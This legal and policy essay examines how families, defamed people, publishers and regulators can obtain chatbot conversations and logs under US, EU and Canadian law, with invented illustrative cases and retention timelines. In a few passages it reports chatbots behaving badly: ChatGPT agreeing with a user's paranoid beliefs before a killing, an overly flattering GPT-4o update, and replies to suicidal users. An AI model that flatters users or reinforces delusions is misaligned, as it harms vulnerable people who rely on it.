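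Pfefferkorn argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that the Act covers conversations with a chatbot, although Congress wrote it with messages between people in mind. For more than 20 years, courts have treated data passing between a person and a website as electronic communications, even though a computer is at the other end. They have also counted search queries and answers typed into online forms as contents, and prompts look much like these. Pfefferkorn reads the definition of contents as including the chatbot's replies too, because it covers any information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a communication.

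The argument about contents is persuasive, but it matters only if the Act also covers the company. The Act's rule for remote computing services applies only if the company may access the contents solely for storage and processing, and many chatbot providers also use conversations to train models. In *Snap v. Superior Court* (2024), a California appeals court held that the Act did not cover Snap and Meta because they used customers' content for their own business. The California Supreme Court then agreed to review that decision.

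On December 3, 2026, federal judge Jacqueline Scott Corley found that OpenAI had failed to show that the Act applies to ChatGPT, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She was deciding whether to keep court documents secret, and her finding was only that OpenAI had not proved its claim, so the company could still make a better argument in future. If other judges go further and hold that the Act does not apply, civil claimants will find it easier to get chats, but users will lose a statute that requires police to get a warrant. Victims' lawyers and privacy advocates therefore have reason to want opposite rulings.

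### A bereaved family

A family with the dead person's unlocked phone can obtain the conversations nearly as easily as a living user can. Adam Raine's parents found his conversations on his phone after he died. Without the phone or the password, a family needs the provider's help.

Google lets users choose someone to receive their Gmail after they die, and Microsoft lets them give a trusted contact read-only access to stored files. OpenAI has no comparable setting, according to a comparison on the personal website veda.ng. BGR notes that people can email OpenAI a request on someone else's behalf, but the law may not oblige the company to grant it. In *Ajemian v. Yahoo* (2017), the highest court in Massachusetts held that a dead man's personal representatives could consent to the release of his emails, so the Stored Communications Act allowed Yahoo to hand them over but did not require it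 to.

Most US states have also adopted a uniform law on dead people's digital property. It gives an executor the contents of messages only if the user agreed, for example in a will, which a 16-year-old generally cannot make. Otherwise, the executor gets a catalogue of who wrote to whom and when, which for a chatbot account would reveal little except that the user wrote to a chatbot. However, the uniform law bases its definition of protected messages largely on the Stored Communications Act. If the Act does not cover ChatGPT, an executor could argue that the chats are ordinary digital property, like photographs in a cloud account, which the company must hand over unless the user or a court has forbidden it.

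German heirs have a stronger right. In 2018, the Federal Court of Justice ruled for the parents of a 15-year-old girl who had been killed by an underground train in Berlin. They wanted to read her Facebook messages to learn whether her death was a suicide. The court held that they had inherited her contract with Facebook, as they would any other contract, and could therefore access her account.

An estate may also need the chats of a relative of the person it represents. When the estate of Suzanne Adams, Stein-Erik Soelberg's mother, sued in December 2025, its complaint said that OpenAI had declined to provide his full chat history. The estate had to rely on conversations that Soelberg had posted on social media, which showed ChatGPT agreeing with his paranoid beliefs but not discussing a plan to kill Adams. His unpublished chats from the last days may therefore be the most important evidence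 in the case. In the Raine case, by contrast, OpenAI itself filed the transcripts under seal to argue that the parents had quoted them selectively.

The law gives some reason to treat the two families differently. Adam's parents represent the user, whereas Soelberg's mother never took part in the chats, so her estate cannot consent to their release. Soelberg's own estate probably could, under the reasoning in *Ajemian*. The mother's estate can still demand the chats in discovery because it is suing OpenAI, but it had to wait for a court's help because in February 2026 the Superior Court of California barred new discovery motions while the coordinated cases were paused. The court did tell the parties to keep negotiating about discovery already under way.

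### Someone the chatbot talked about

A person defamed in someone else's conversation can get the least evidence before suing. Maria Lindqvist, the invented dentist, can question the chatbot herself and ask her patients what they have seen. She can also ask OpenAI to keep inaccurate information about her out of ChatGPT's answers, even if she has no account. A successful request protects her from future answers, but she learns nothing from it about earlier ones.

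In the EU, she could try asking the chatbot provider who received the accusation. The Court of Justice held in *Österreichische Post* (2023) that people can generally demand the identity of those who received their data, not just broad categories of recipients. The provider would object to the search this requires and add that its users have privacy rights too.

If Lindqvist sues the provider, she can ask for that search. Differences in wording matter less here, because most false answers about her will contain her name. Such a search could also replace the chatbot's doubtful count of recipients in Robert Starbuck's case. But if a reader deleted the chat months ago, the provider may no longer have the text or any way to link that reader to it.

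### Someone the user hurt

A victim may first hear of the attacker's chats from the police, who often don't need the provider's help to read them. TechSpot, summarizing a *Washington Post* review of 12 court cases that cited chatbot conversations, reports that officers often find the conversations on a suspect's phone. The police may not share them with the victim during the investigation.

The plaintiffs in the Tumbler Ridge cases have had more success. Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed eight people and then herself in February 2026. Survivors, victims' families and the government of British Columbia are suing OpenAI, and the parties now dispute whether the public may read the chats too. OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Corley to keep them sealed, citing the police investigation, the province's privacy law and the Stored Communications Act. She noted that the police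 had not asked for secrecy and that the province opposed it, and ordered the release of most of the material on December 8.

The Canadian Press reports that Corley made an exception for advice about weapons and explosives, which the plaintiffs had asked her to withhold. She refused their request to remove possible sexual content involving a minor, because ChatGPT's replies to someone who said she was a minor with mental health problems are central to the case. OpenAI had banned Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025, but she opened another. A victim's request therefore has to cover every account the attacker used, and the provider may be the only party able to link those accounts.

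### Why not ask the chatbot again?

A claimant without a transcript can ask the chatbot the same question, but the answer proves little about what an earlier user saw, because the model, hidden instructions and stored memory may all be different.

Even if the system had not changed, chance would still be a problem. Suppose again that one in 200 answers about Lindqvist contains the accusation. If she asks 100 times, there is a 61 percent chance (0.995¹⁰⁰) that she never sees it, so failing to find it would not clear the provider. If she does see it, that shows the current system can produce the accusation, but not that it did so for a stranger in March.

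OpenAI has used a version of this argument in its defence. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for copying its articles to train their models, and quoted answers in which ChatGPT reproduced some of them. OpenAI replied in February 2024 that the newspaper had needed tens of thousands of attempts to get those answers. If so, those answers are poor evidence of what ordinary users receive. Ordinary users' conversations would be more direct evidence, and the newspaper and other publishers later demanded them.

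### How publishers obtained strangers' chats

On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang issued a *preservation order* requiring OpenAI to keep the ChatGPT output data that it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had deleted. The publishers suspected that some people used ChatGPT to get around paywalls and then deleted the evidence. OpenAI objected, but in June Judge Sidney Stein called it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they might be infringing copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

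The users who wrote the chats had almost no say. Belanger (2025), in *Judge denies creating "mass surveillance program" harming all ChatGPT users*, reports that two users tried to intervene and failed. The first filed on behalf of his company, and Wang rejected his request because a lawyer should have drafted it.

OpenAI's duty to save new data ended on September 26, 2025, under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). It still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except for data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to keep saving output from accounts linked to websites the publishers had identified.

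National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) describes a separate dispute over whether OpenAI had to hand over the chats it had kept. OpenAI held tens of billions of conversation logs. In July 2025, the publishers asked the court for a sample of 120 million. OpenAI offered 20 million, from which its software would first remove names and other private details, and the publishers accepted. In October, OpenAI instead proposed to search the 20 million itself and produce only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. In November, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, and Stein upheld the order in January 2026.

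Stein agreed with Wang that even a conversation unrelated to the publishers could be relevant to *fair use*, the doctrine that permits some copying without permission. If ChatGPT rarely reproduces articles, for example, that might help OpenAI's defence. He also held that a judge does not have to choose the least burdensome form of discovery. OpenAI relied on a precedent about secretly recorded phone calls, but Stein answered that ChatGPT's users had submitted their words voluntarily.

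Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* reports that OpenAI had compared the demand to making Google hand over "millions of irrelevant Gmail messages". The comparison fits what users write, which can be as private as any email, but not the answers, because OpenAI's own product generated them and the lawsuit is partly about its output.

On March 9, 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it installed a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026), in *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases*, describe these logs as recently discovered and report that the parties still had to discuss privacy protections. The figure of 108 million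 in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* is therefore the total for both orders, although its wording could suggest 108 million on top of the first 20 million.

Removing names from the logs makes people harder to identify, but not anonymous. In 2006, AOL released about 20 million search queries with numbers in place of usernames, and *New York Times* reporters identified a woman in Georgia from her searches. AOL had put its data on the open internet, whereas a court order forbids the publishers' lawyers and experts to disclose the chats or use them commercially. The order probably protects people better than the software that removes names, since people describe their lives to a chatbot in far more detail than in a search box.

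In July 2026, the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI, alleging that it had deleted conversation logs and concealed for two years that it had tools to search ChatGPT's outputs for their work, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. Stein had not yet ruled on fair use in November, when *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reported that he had accepted 56 briefs from outside organizations.

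### Do publishers really have it easier than families?

The publishers obtained a sample of 20 million strangers' conversations because OpenAI was the defendant in their lawsuit, and the newspaper had been suing for about two years by the time Stein upheld the order. It looks unjust by comparison that a murdered woman's estate cannot get her son's conversations, but a family that sues OpenAI can use discovery too. The family's request is also simpler, because one user's conversations are plainly relevant to that user's death and the provider can find them by looking up the account.

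The publishers' sample would also be useless to most victims. Suppose OpenAI holds 20 billion logs and 50 of them contain the accusation against Lindqvist. A random sample of 20 million logs has only about a 5 percent chance of including one of those 50. If it does, the software may have removed her name. She would do better with the search OpenAI offered the publishers in October 2025, which would find the relevant answers and expose far fewer strangers' conversations. If OpenAI has the search tools the publishers describe, it should also be able to search for a person's name.

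Families are still at a disadvantage before they sue. A newspaper can test whether a chatbot reproduces its articles, but a family may need the chats to learn whether it has a case. US courts rarely order discovery before someone sues, and a federal court may dismiss a complaint that contains too little detail. English courts, by contrast, can order a likely defendant to disclose documents before a claim starts if this might settle the dispute or save costs.

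Families also lose evidence through delay. They may not suspect a chatbot for months, and by then any chats the user deleted may be gone. The preservation order in the copyright case may have saved some of this evidence by chance. Soelberg and his mother died in August 2025, while the order was in force, so OpenAI should still have any chats he deleted that summer.

### Privilege

People who sue over a chatbot's answers may have to show the other side much of what they typed. *Privilege*, the right to withhold certain confidential communications, does not cover chatbot conversations as such. TechSpot describes a teenager, R.K.C., who sued four social media companies over addiction and mental health problems. The companies' lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history, in which he had asked what his father meant by a remark about a possible million-dollar settlement. His lawyer says the messages did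 not affect the outcome, but the prospect of having their chats examined could discourage other users from suing.

Two rulings from February 2026 concern people who used a chatbot to prepare for a legal dispute. In *United States v. Heppner*, Bradley Heppner, a financial executive under investigation for fraud, had asked Anthropic's Claude about possible defences and later shared the results with his lawyers. Judge Jed Rakoff let prosecutors read the chats. He reasoned that Heppner could not expect confidentiality, because Claude is not a lawyer and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose users' data. Rakoff also refused to treat the chats as *work product* (material prepared for a lawsuit, which the other side usually cannot see), because Heppner's lawyers had not asked him to use Claude.

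In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a magistrate judge in Michigan reached the opposite result for a woman who was representing herself in an employment case. Her former employer wanted records of her use of AI. The judge held that the records were work product and that she did not give up that protection by typing her thoughts into ChatGPT, because doing so did not disclose them to her opponent.

The rulings conflict less than their results suggest. Sohyon Warner had no lawyer, so she prepared her own case, whereas Heppner had lawyers and acted without their instructions. The federal rule for civil cases also expressly protects material that a party prepares, but Heppner's case was criminal. The courts do disagree about how much it matters that a chatbot company can read what people type. Neither ruling would protect the conversations that allegedly harmed someone like Adam Raine, since he did not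 write them to prepare for a lawsuit.

### The EU's new disclosure rules

Courts in most EU countries have nothing as broad as American discovery. The revised Product Liability Directive, which takes effect on December 9, 2026, gives injured people a limited version. Once a claimant has presented enough facts and evidence to make a claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. It can also require the defendant to present technical evidence, such as a log full of model settings, in a form that people can understand.

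If a company refuses to disclose the evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. The claimant still has to prove that the defect caused the harm, unless another presumption applies. Courts must presume causation if the product is defective and the harm is of a kind that typically results from such a defect. They must also presume a defect, causation or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant has shown that they are likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

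The rules would help a family that has part of a conversation and wants the rest. They would be less help to a family that has only a suspicion, because it must first show that its claim is plausible. They may also do little about deleted chats, since a company can disclose only what it still has. A family whose evidence was deleted would have to rely on the presumption for cases that are excessively difficult to prove, and persuade a court that this presumption covers missing evidence as well as complicated technology.

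The directive covers death, physical injury and "medically recognised" damage to psychological health. A diagnosed psychosis could therefore qualify without any physical injury, but ordinary distress could not. The directive does not cover reputational harm or purely financial losses, so neither Lindqvist nor a user given a wrong tax answer could rely on it.

Providers also have a good argument that a chatbot's answer is information, not a product. The directive covers software, but its introductory text excludes information, such as the content of an e-book. In *Krone-Verlag* (2021), a woman followed a newspaper's advice to leave grated horseradish on her skin for hours, when the author had meant minutes, and suffered a painful reaction. The EU's Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A provider will compare its chatbot's answer to that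 advice. The claimant can reply that a newspaper only carries advice, whereas the chatbot's software composes the answer, and that the defect is in the software.

The directive applies only to products that reach the market on or after the start date, so earlier deaths remain under the old rules. An update that substantially changes an existing chatbot can count as a new product. EU countries must write the directive into national law by the same date, and Germany's cabinet approved a bill to do so in December 2025. If a country misses that deadline, a claimant cannot sue a private company on the directive alone, but national courts must interpret their existing law to fit the directive as far as they can.

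## What must providers record and report?

A victim's chances may depend on what the law made the provider keep months before anyone thought of suing. Discussions of chatbot "logging" tend to mix up four duties:

- *Keeping transcripts* preserves what the user and the chatbot wrote.
- *Keeping technical logs* preserves the conditions that produced each answer, such as the model version.
- *Counting events* produces totals, such as how often a chatbot referred users to a suicide hotline.
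- *Reporting serious incidents* tells an authority about a particular harm, such as a death.

A provider can perform any one of these duties without the others. If a law requires only an annual count of referrals, for instance, the provider can add up the referrals and delete every conversation.

### What a useful log contains

Suppose a chatbot has told a stranger that Maria Lindqvist, the invented dentist, stole painkillers. An expert who wanted to reconstruct why would need these items:

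- *Model version.* Providers replace their models often, and some services send different messages to different models. The log has to identify the model that wrote each answer. The provider also has to keep a working copy of that model, because its name is useless if nobody can run it.
- *Hidden instructions.* The expert needs the exact text in force at that moment. A provider can store each version once and record its number in the log, so this costs very little.
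- *Stored memory.* Memory changes as the user keeps chatting, so the log needs a copy of what the software supplied for this answer. The user may have complained about Lindqvist weeks earlier.
- *Retrieved documents.* If the chatbot searched the web, a page about a different Lindqvist would suggest a mix-up, while the absence of any such page would suggest that the model made the story up. The log should hold the passages themselves, since a web page can change.
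- *Sampling settings.* These include how much randomness the provider allowed and the number that started the random choices. Even with both, small differences in how computers do the arithmetic can change the words.
- *Classifier scores.* A *classifier* is an automated system that labels conversations, for example as showing a risk of suicide. The log should record the score, the time, the level that triggers action and what the software then did.
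- *Human review.* If an employee read the conversation, the log should show who, when and what they decided.

An expert who has the right model and inputs can rerun the conversation many times, changing one condition at a time. If the accusation appears in 40 of 1,000 reruns that include the retrieved page and in none that leave it out, the page probably contributed, even if nobody can trace how the model got from the page to the accusation.

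Classifier scores and review notes show what the provider knew and when, which matters for proving recklessness or actual malice. A log without them could fully explain an answer and still lack the best evidence against the provider.

### The EU's logging rules

The EU's AI Act has detailed logging rules, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. These systems "shall technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)", according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* explains that the logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system once it is in use.

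Article 19, as reproduced by the legal consultancy activeMind.legal, requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose. They must keep them for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for *deployers*, the organisations that use a system in their work.

None of these articles expressly requires a transcript. Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for certain biometric identification systems. For other systems, it states only the purposes the logs must serve. A provider might therefore comply without keeping the full text of every answer, and an expert might then be unable to reconstruct a particular answer.

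Most general chatbots fall outside these rules because the Act classifies systems mainly by their intended purpose. According to National Law Review, one category covers listed uses, including employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The other covers AI in products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices. A chatbot for general conversation fits neither category, even if a user regularly discusses suicide with it. *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) describes the Act as treating companion chatbots as low-risk, with only basic transparency duties.

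The same technology can be high-risk in another setting. A company that sells a chatbot to treat depression may be selling a medical device. An employer that turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants can take on the duties of a high-risk provider.

Even high-risk systems do not have to meet the logging rules yet. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, timeline updated October 2026). AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, notes that the delay does not cover the transparency duties of systems that interact directly with people. Chatbot providers must therefore already make sure people know they are dealing with AI, but this duty does not create a record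 of what the chatbot told them.

### When one death counts as an incident

The AI Act's rules on serious incidents cover general chatbots. A single death, or serious harm to one person's health, counts as a serious incident if an AI system directly or indirectly led to it. Article 55 requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models with *systemic risk*, to track and document such incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. These companies include the makers of the leading chatbots. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it in August 2026.

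A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines. Signatories, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agree to report a death within 10 days of learning that their model was involved, and serious harm to physical or mental health within 15 days. They also agree to keep incident documentation for at least five years. For a general chatbot, this is longer than the six months that Article 19 requires for high-risk logs.

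But the deadline starts only when the provider learns that its model was involved, and a provider may see only that a user has stopped logging in. The provider must then decide whether the conversation led to the death, a link it may be denying in court. The report goes to the AI Office, so the family does not automatically see it.

American laws on reporting AI incidents mostly concern disasters much larger than harm to one user. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. These include harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. They also include deaths or injuries that result from a model being stolen or from a developer losing control of one. A suicide after an ordinary conversation fits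 none of these descriptions. New York's RAISE Act, also from 2025, similarly focuses on catastrophic harm.

### Counting referrals

California has a separate law for individual users in crisis, SB 243, which has been in force since January 2026. It covers *companion chatbots*, defined as systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. It excludes bots used only for customer service and similar business purposes. The definition depends on what a system can do, so it probably covers ChatGPT, even though many people use it only for work.

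Operators must have a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include a message that refers users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a hotline. Operators must publish details of the protocol on their websites.

From July 1, 2027, providers must report annually to California's Office of Suicide Prevention. Each report gives the number of crisis referrals in the previous calendar year and describes the provider's protocols for responding to suicidal users and for preventing the chatbot from encouraging suicide. It cannot contain personal information about users, and the office will publish the data.

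The count omits most of what someone would need to judge the protocol, including how many different people received a referral, what the chatbot wrote afterwards, and whether anyone died. It also leaves out users whose distress the software missed, so a company with a poor classifier may report a reassuringly low number.

OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to seek help in more than 100 messages. Each of those messages might have counted as a referral, and the annual total would not have shown that he died.

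The number of referrals will also be very large. Fraser and colleagues calculate from OpenAI's figures that ChatGPT has more than a million suicide-related conversations a week. If each led to one referral, the total would exceed 50 million a year. A regulator could not tell from that total how many other users the chatbot had failed.

SB 243 also lets people injured by a violation sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. They would need to prove that the protocol failed in a particular conversation, but the law does not require the company to keep that conversation.

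Other states have similar rules. Washington's 2026 law requires operators to publish on their websites how many crisis referrals they make, and Oregon's provides for reports to the state health authority. New York's AI companion law, in force since November 2025, requires a protocol for suicidal users but no report, so the state won't routinely learn even how often companies use the protocol.

### Canada's Bill C-34

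Canada's digital safety bill, *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026), would require much more information. It covers publicly available chatbots that can simulate a lasting human-like relationship, if they have at least the number of users set by regulation or the government designates them as risky. Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026) describes the bill as among the first Canadian laws to impose safety duties directly on chatbot operators.

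If a user expressed suicidal thoughts or an intention to seriously hurt someone, the chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation immediately and direct the user to a suitable crisis service where a person was available right then. Providers would also have to reduce the risk that their chatbots pose as humans or licensed professionals, manipulate users into unhealthy attachments, or encourage suicide or violence.

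Each provider would submit a *digital safety plan* to a new regulator and publish a version of it. The plan would have to include:

- the provider's assessment of the risks, its measures against them and how well they work
- the number of harmful answers and failures that users reported, and what the provider did about them
- the staff and other resources it devotes to compliance
- a summary of any research it has conducted on harm from its chatbot
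- its criteria, if any, for telling police that a user may kill or seriously injure someone, along with the number of referrals, the agencies and the circumstances

The summary of internal research could be the most valuable part for victims, because it might show that a company knew about a danger before somebody was hurt. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) warns that published plans could show plaintiffs how to build class actions. That prospect could also discourage research, since a company that never studies a risk has no findings to summarize. A provider could also leave trade secrets and confidential technical information out of the published version.

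The bill requires providers to disclose any criteria they have for a *police referral*, meaning a provider's own decision to report a user's conversation to the police. It does not require them to have such criteria. The regulator would have to issue guidelines on when providers should notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. The public version of the plan would give the number of referrals but could not describe their circumstances.

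Researchers would get limited access to the data behind each plan. The regulator could accredit organisations whose main purpose is research or education and show them an inventory of this data. It could then order a provider to give named researchers access to data in the inventory. But the inventory excludes the content of users' conversations. A researcher might learn how many conversations a classifier flagged, for example, but could not read them through this procedure to check whether the classifier was right.

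The bill might still require providers to keep some conversations. Section 25 would make them keep all records "necessary to determine whether the operator is complying with its duties". An inspector could hardly check whether a chatbot had interrupted a suicidal user without seeing part of the exchange. But the section sets no retention period, and regulations could narrow the requirement.

The bill's rule for social media is much more specific. A platform that removes content inciting violence or terrorism would have to keep the content and related data for one year and then, in most cases, destroy it. The bill has no equivalent rule for the same words in a chatbot conversation. It also doesn't list defamation or bad financial advice among the harms it covers, so the records it requires would rarely help someone like Lindqvist.

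The new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission of Canada, would have three to five members. According to the Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*, the commission would assess the plans and audit providers. It could order a company to comply and impose penalties of up to C$10 million or 3 percent of its global revenue, whichever is greater. For offences such as defying an order, a court could impose fines of up to C$20 million or 5 percent. In *OpenMedia to CHPC*, Schuler reports that the digital rights group OpenMedia asked MPs in November to make the regulator more independent and to build protection for users' rights into the plans.

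The bill is still some way from becoming law. The government introduced it on June 10, 2026, and the House of Commons heritage committee planned to start hearings in the week of November 16. On December 1, Marc Miller, the minister responsible, said he was open to "reasonable" amendments (Karadeglija, 2026, *Government open to amending digital safety bill*). Four days later, the committee had one day of public testimony left and expected to consider amendments in the new year (MediaPolicy.ca, 2026, *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*). The governing Liberals have a majority, so they can decide which amendments pass.

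Passing the bill would not bring immediate reports either. *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) quotes an opposition MP who cited the government's estimate that the regulator would need 12 to 18 months or more to start working. DLA Piper thinks it may take years for every provision to come into force.

### Duties to delete

Other laws give providers reasons to delete conversations. Under the GDPR, *data minimisation* means a company may use only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, and *storage limitation* means it may keep identifiable data only as long as it needs it. People can also demand erasure in some circumstances, for example after withdrawing the consent the company relied on. The GDPR sets no fixed retention period for chat logs, but a provider would find it hard to justify keeping every conversation forever in case somebody sues.

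The GDPR's right to erasure has exceptions for data that a company needs for legal claims or must keep under EU or national law. A legislature could therefore require providers to keep certain logs without amending the GDPR. The AI Act's requirement is weaker, since Article 19 lets data protection law override its six-month minimum for keeping logs. The European Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that negotiations are continuing.

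Article 18 of the GDPR can also help preserve evidence. It lets a person ask a company to keep their data after the company no longer needs it, if the person needs it for a legal claim. A user could invoke this before the provider deletes an old conversation. Lindqvist might be able to as well, because a false statement about her is her personal data even in someone else's chat, but she would have to know about the statement before the provider deleted it.

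The United States has no general federal privacy law. California lets residents ask large businesses to delete information collected from them, with exceptions, and bars those businesses from keeping personal information longer than reasonably necessary. Federal rules prohibit online services from indefinitely keeping information collected from children under 13.

### A harm discovered too late

The time limit for suing can be much longer than the life of a log. Suppose a 20-year-old in California has been discussing suicide with a chatbot whose provider removes deleted chats within 30 days, as OpenAI says it does. All the dates and events here are invented:

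| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 10, 2027 | The user deletes the conversations. |
| March 12, 2027 | The user dies. |
| April 9, 2027 | The provider finishes removing the conversations and their logs. |
| November 20, 2027 | A friend tells the parents about the chatbot. |
| December 1, 2027 | Their lawyer asks the provider to preserve its records. |
| July 1, 2028 | The provider's annual reporting date under SB 243 arrives. |
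| March 12, 2029 | California's usual two-year limit for a wrongful death suit ends. |

When the lawyer's letter arrives, the log has been gone for nearly eight months, but the parents still have more than 15 months to sue. The provider probably did nothing wrong by deleting the log, since it had no reason to expect a lawsuit. If a classifier had flagged the final conversation and an employee had read it, the parents could argue that the provider should have expected one.

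A six-month retention rule like the AI Act's would not have preserved the log, because the minimum period would have ended in September. A one-year rule like the one for social media in Bill C-34 would have required the provider to keep it until March 2028. The July 2028 report might count any referrals the user received, but only in a statewide or larger total.

Defamation can produce an even longer gap. California normally allows one year to sue, but its courts can delay the start of that year when the statement was hidden from the person it was about. In *Manguso v. Oceanside Unified School District* (1979), an appeals court applied this exception to a teacher who discovered a damaging letter that had been in her confidential personnel file for years. A private chatbot answer is at least as hard to find. The exception could give Lindqvist more time to sue, but it cannot recover the answer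 if the provider has deleted it.

### Should providers have to keep everything?

The timeline is the best argument for a general retention mandate, which would make providers keep every conversation for a fixed period, perhaps two or three years. Someone who does not know they have been harmed will not send a preservation letter. Providers also choose how long to keep the evidence, and deleting it quickly may protect them from claims. A mandate would treat all providers alike, so a careful company would not make itself easier to sue by keeping better records.

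Keeping records can also help providers, as OpenAI's use of the full transcripts in the Raine case shows. Other industries already have similar requirements. For example, American securities rules require brokers to keep business communications, including private messages to a single customer, for at least three years.

But a broker's messages are mostly about money, while people talk to chatbots about their marriages, illnesses and crimes. A general mandate would make providers keep all of this even after users had asked them to delete it. If one conversation in a million led to a legal claim, then for each useful conversation the provider would be storing 999,999 others that hackers could steal or the police could demand.

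In the EU, a general mandate to store chatbot conversations might not survive a court challenge. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court of Justice struck down a directive that made telecoms companies keep records of everybody's calls and messages for six months to two years, partly because it covered people with no link to serious crime. A chatbot mandate would also store what people said, which the directive did not. Defenders could argue that the mandate would serve civil claims and could restrict police access, but it would still cover practically every user.

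The privacy objections are much weaker for records that contain no personal details. A provider could keep old models, hidden instructions and classifier settings for years without keeping anyone's conversation. If a transcript survived on the user's phone, an expert could use these records to try to reproduce the conditions that led to an answer. This would not help the parents in the timeline, who have no transcript.

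A better compromise for them would be to require a provider to keep the full log for a few years once a classifier flags a serious risk, a user reports a harmful answer, or the company learns of a death. Providers would still delete most conversations on schedule. In the timeline, this rule would have preserved the evidence if a classifier had flagged the conversation on the last night. But it would probably miss the accusation against Lindqvist, because a classifier built to detect suicide or violence isn't designed to flag an answer about dentists.

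## Who can detect a pattern of harm across users?

When a classifier flags one suicidal user's conversation, it does not show whether the chatbot is failing only that user or many others too. Someone has to compare different users' conversations to find out, but most people who might do this see only a few.

| Observer | What they can see | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Every conversation it still stores | What users do after they stop typing |
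| Regulator | The records and figures it demands | Problems it has not thought to ask about |
| Researchers | Public or donated chats, and answers to their own tests | How often ordinary users get such answers |
| Journalists | Transcripts from families, and sources inside companies | Harms that nobody brings to them |
| Plaintiffs' lawyers | Clients' chats, and company records through discovery | Harms too small to sue over |
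| Clinicians | Symptoms, diagnoses and outcomes | Chats that patients do not mention |
| Users who compare notes | Their own chats and each other's | People who do not realize anything went wrong |

A regulator can come closest to seeing what the provider sees. Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026) reports that by mid-June 2026 several US states had subpoenaed OpenAI over the safety of its users. The FTC had already sent its orders about companion chatbots. But a subpoena for existing records will not produce a count the company has never made, and a regulator worried about teenagers may never ask about other harms, such as false accusations against dentists.

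Clinicians know what happened to a patient, and the AI provider usually doesn't, but clinicians may never learn that the patient used a chatbot. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts that she kept from her therapist, parents and best friend. One review of psychiatrists' case notes found 38 patients whose chatbot use may have harmed their mental health. That number includes only patients who mentioned a chatbot and whose psychiatrist recorded it.

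Journalists can find out how a company handles the cases it does notice. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that a tiny group at OpenAI had millions of messages to go through and could not keep up with the disturbing ones. The lawyers in California's coordinated cases can compare the transcripts of dozens of clients, though confidentiality orders often stop lawyers from publishing what a company hands over. Both groups mostly hear about deaths and dramatic delusions, because those cases lead people to call a reporter or a lawyer.

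Users can notice a fault fastest when it is common and easy to recognize. After OpenAI's overly flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025, people posted screenshots of absurd praise within days. They could do this because so many of them were getting similar answers. When a harm is rare, each affected user sees one odd conversation and has no reason to think anyone else had a similar one.

### How many conversations would an outsider need?

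Suppose a chatbot causes a certain harm in one of every 100,000 conversations, and a researcher tests it with conversations that resemble a random sample of real ones. The chance of seeing no harm in *n* conversations is 0.99999ⁿ, so the researcher needs about 300,000 conversations for a 95 percent chance of seeing the harm at least once. With 50,000 conversations, the chance is 39 percent.

If a harm occurs in one of every 100,000 conversations, it happens 10,000 times a day on a service with a billion daily conversations. The rate and volume are made up, but they show how a harm can be practically invisible to outsiders but still appear regularly in the provider's records.

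The researcher also learns very little about the rate from one case. Estimating the rate to within about 20 percent would take roughly 100 cases, which means 10 million conversations.

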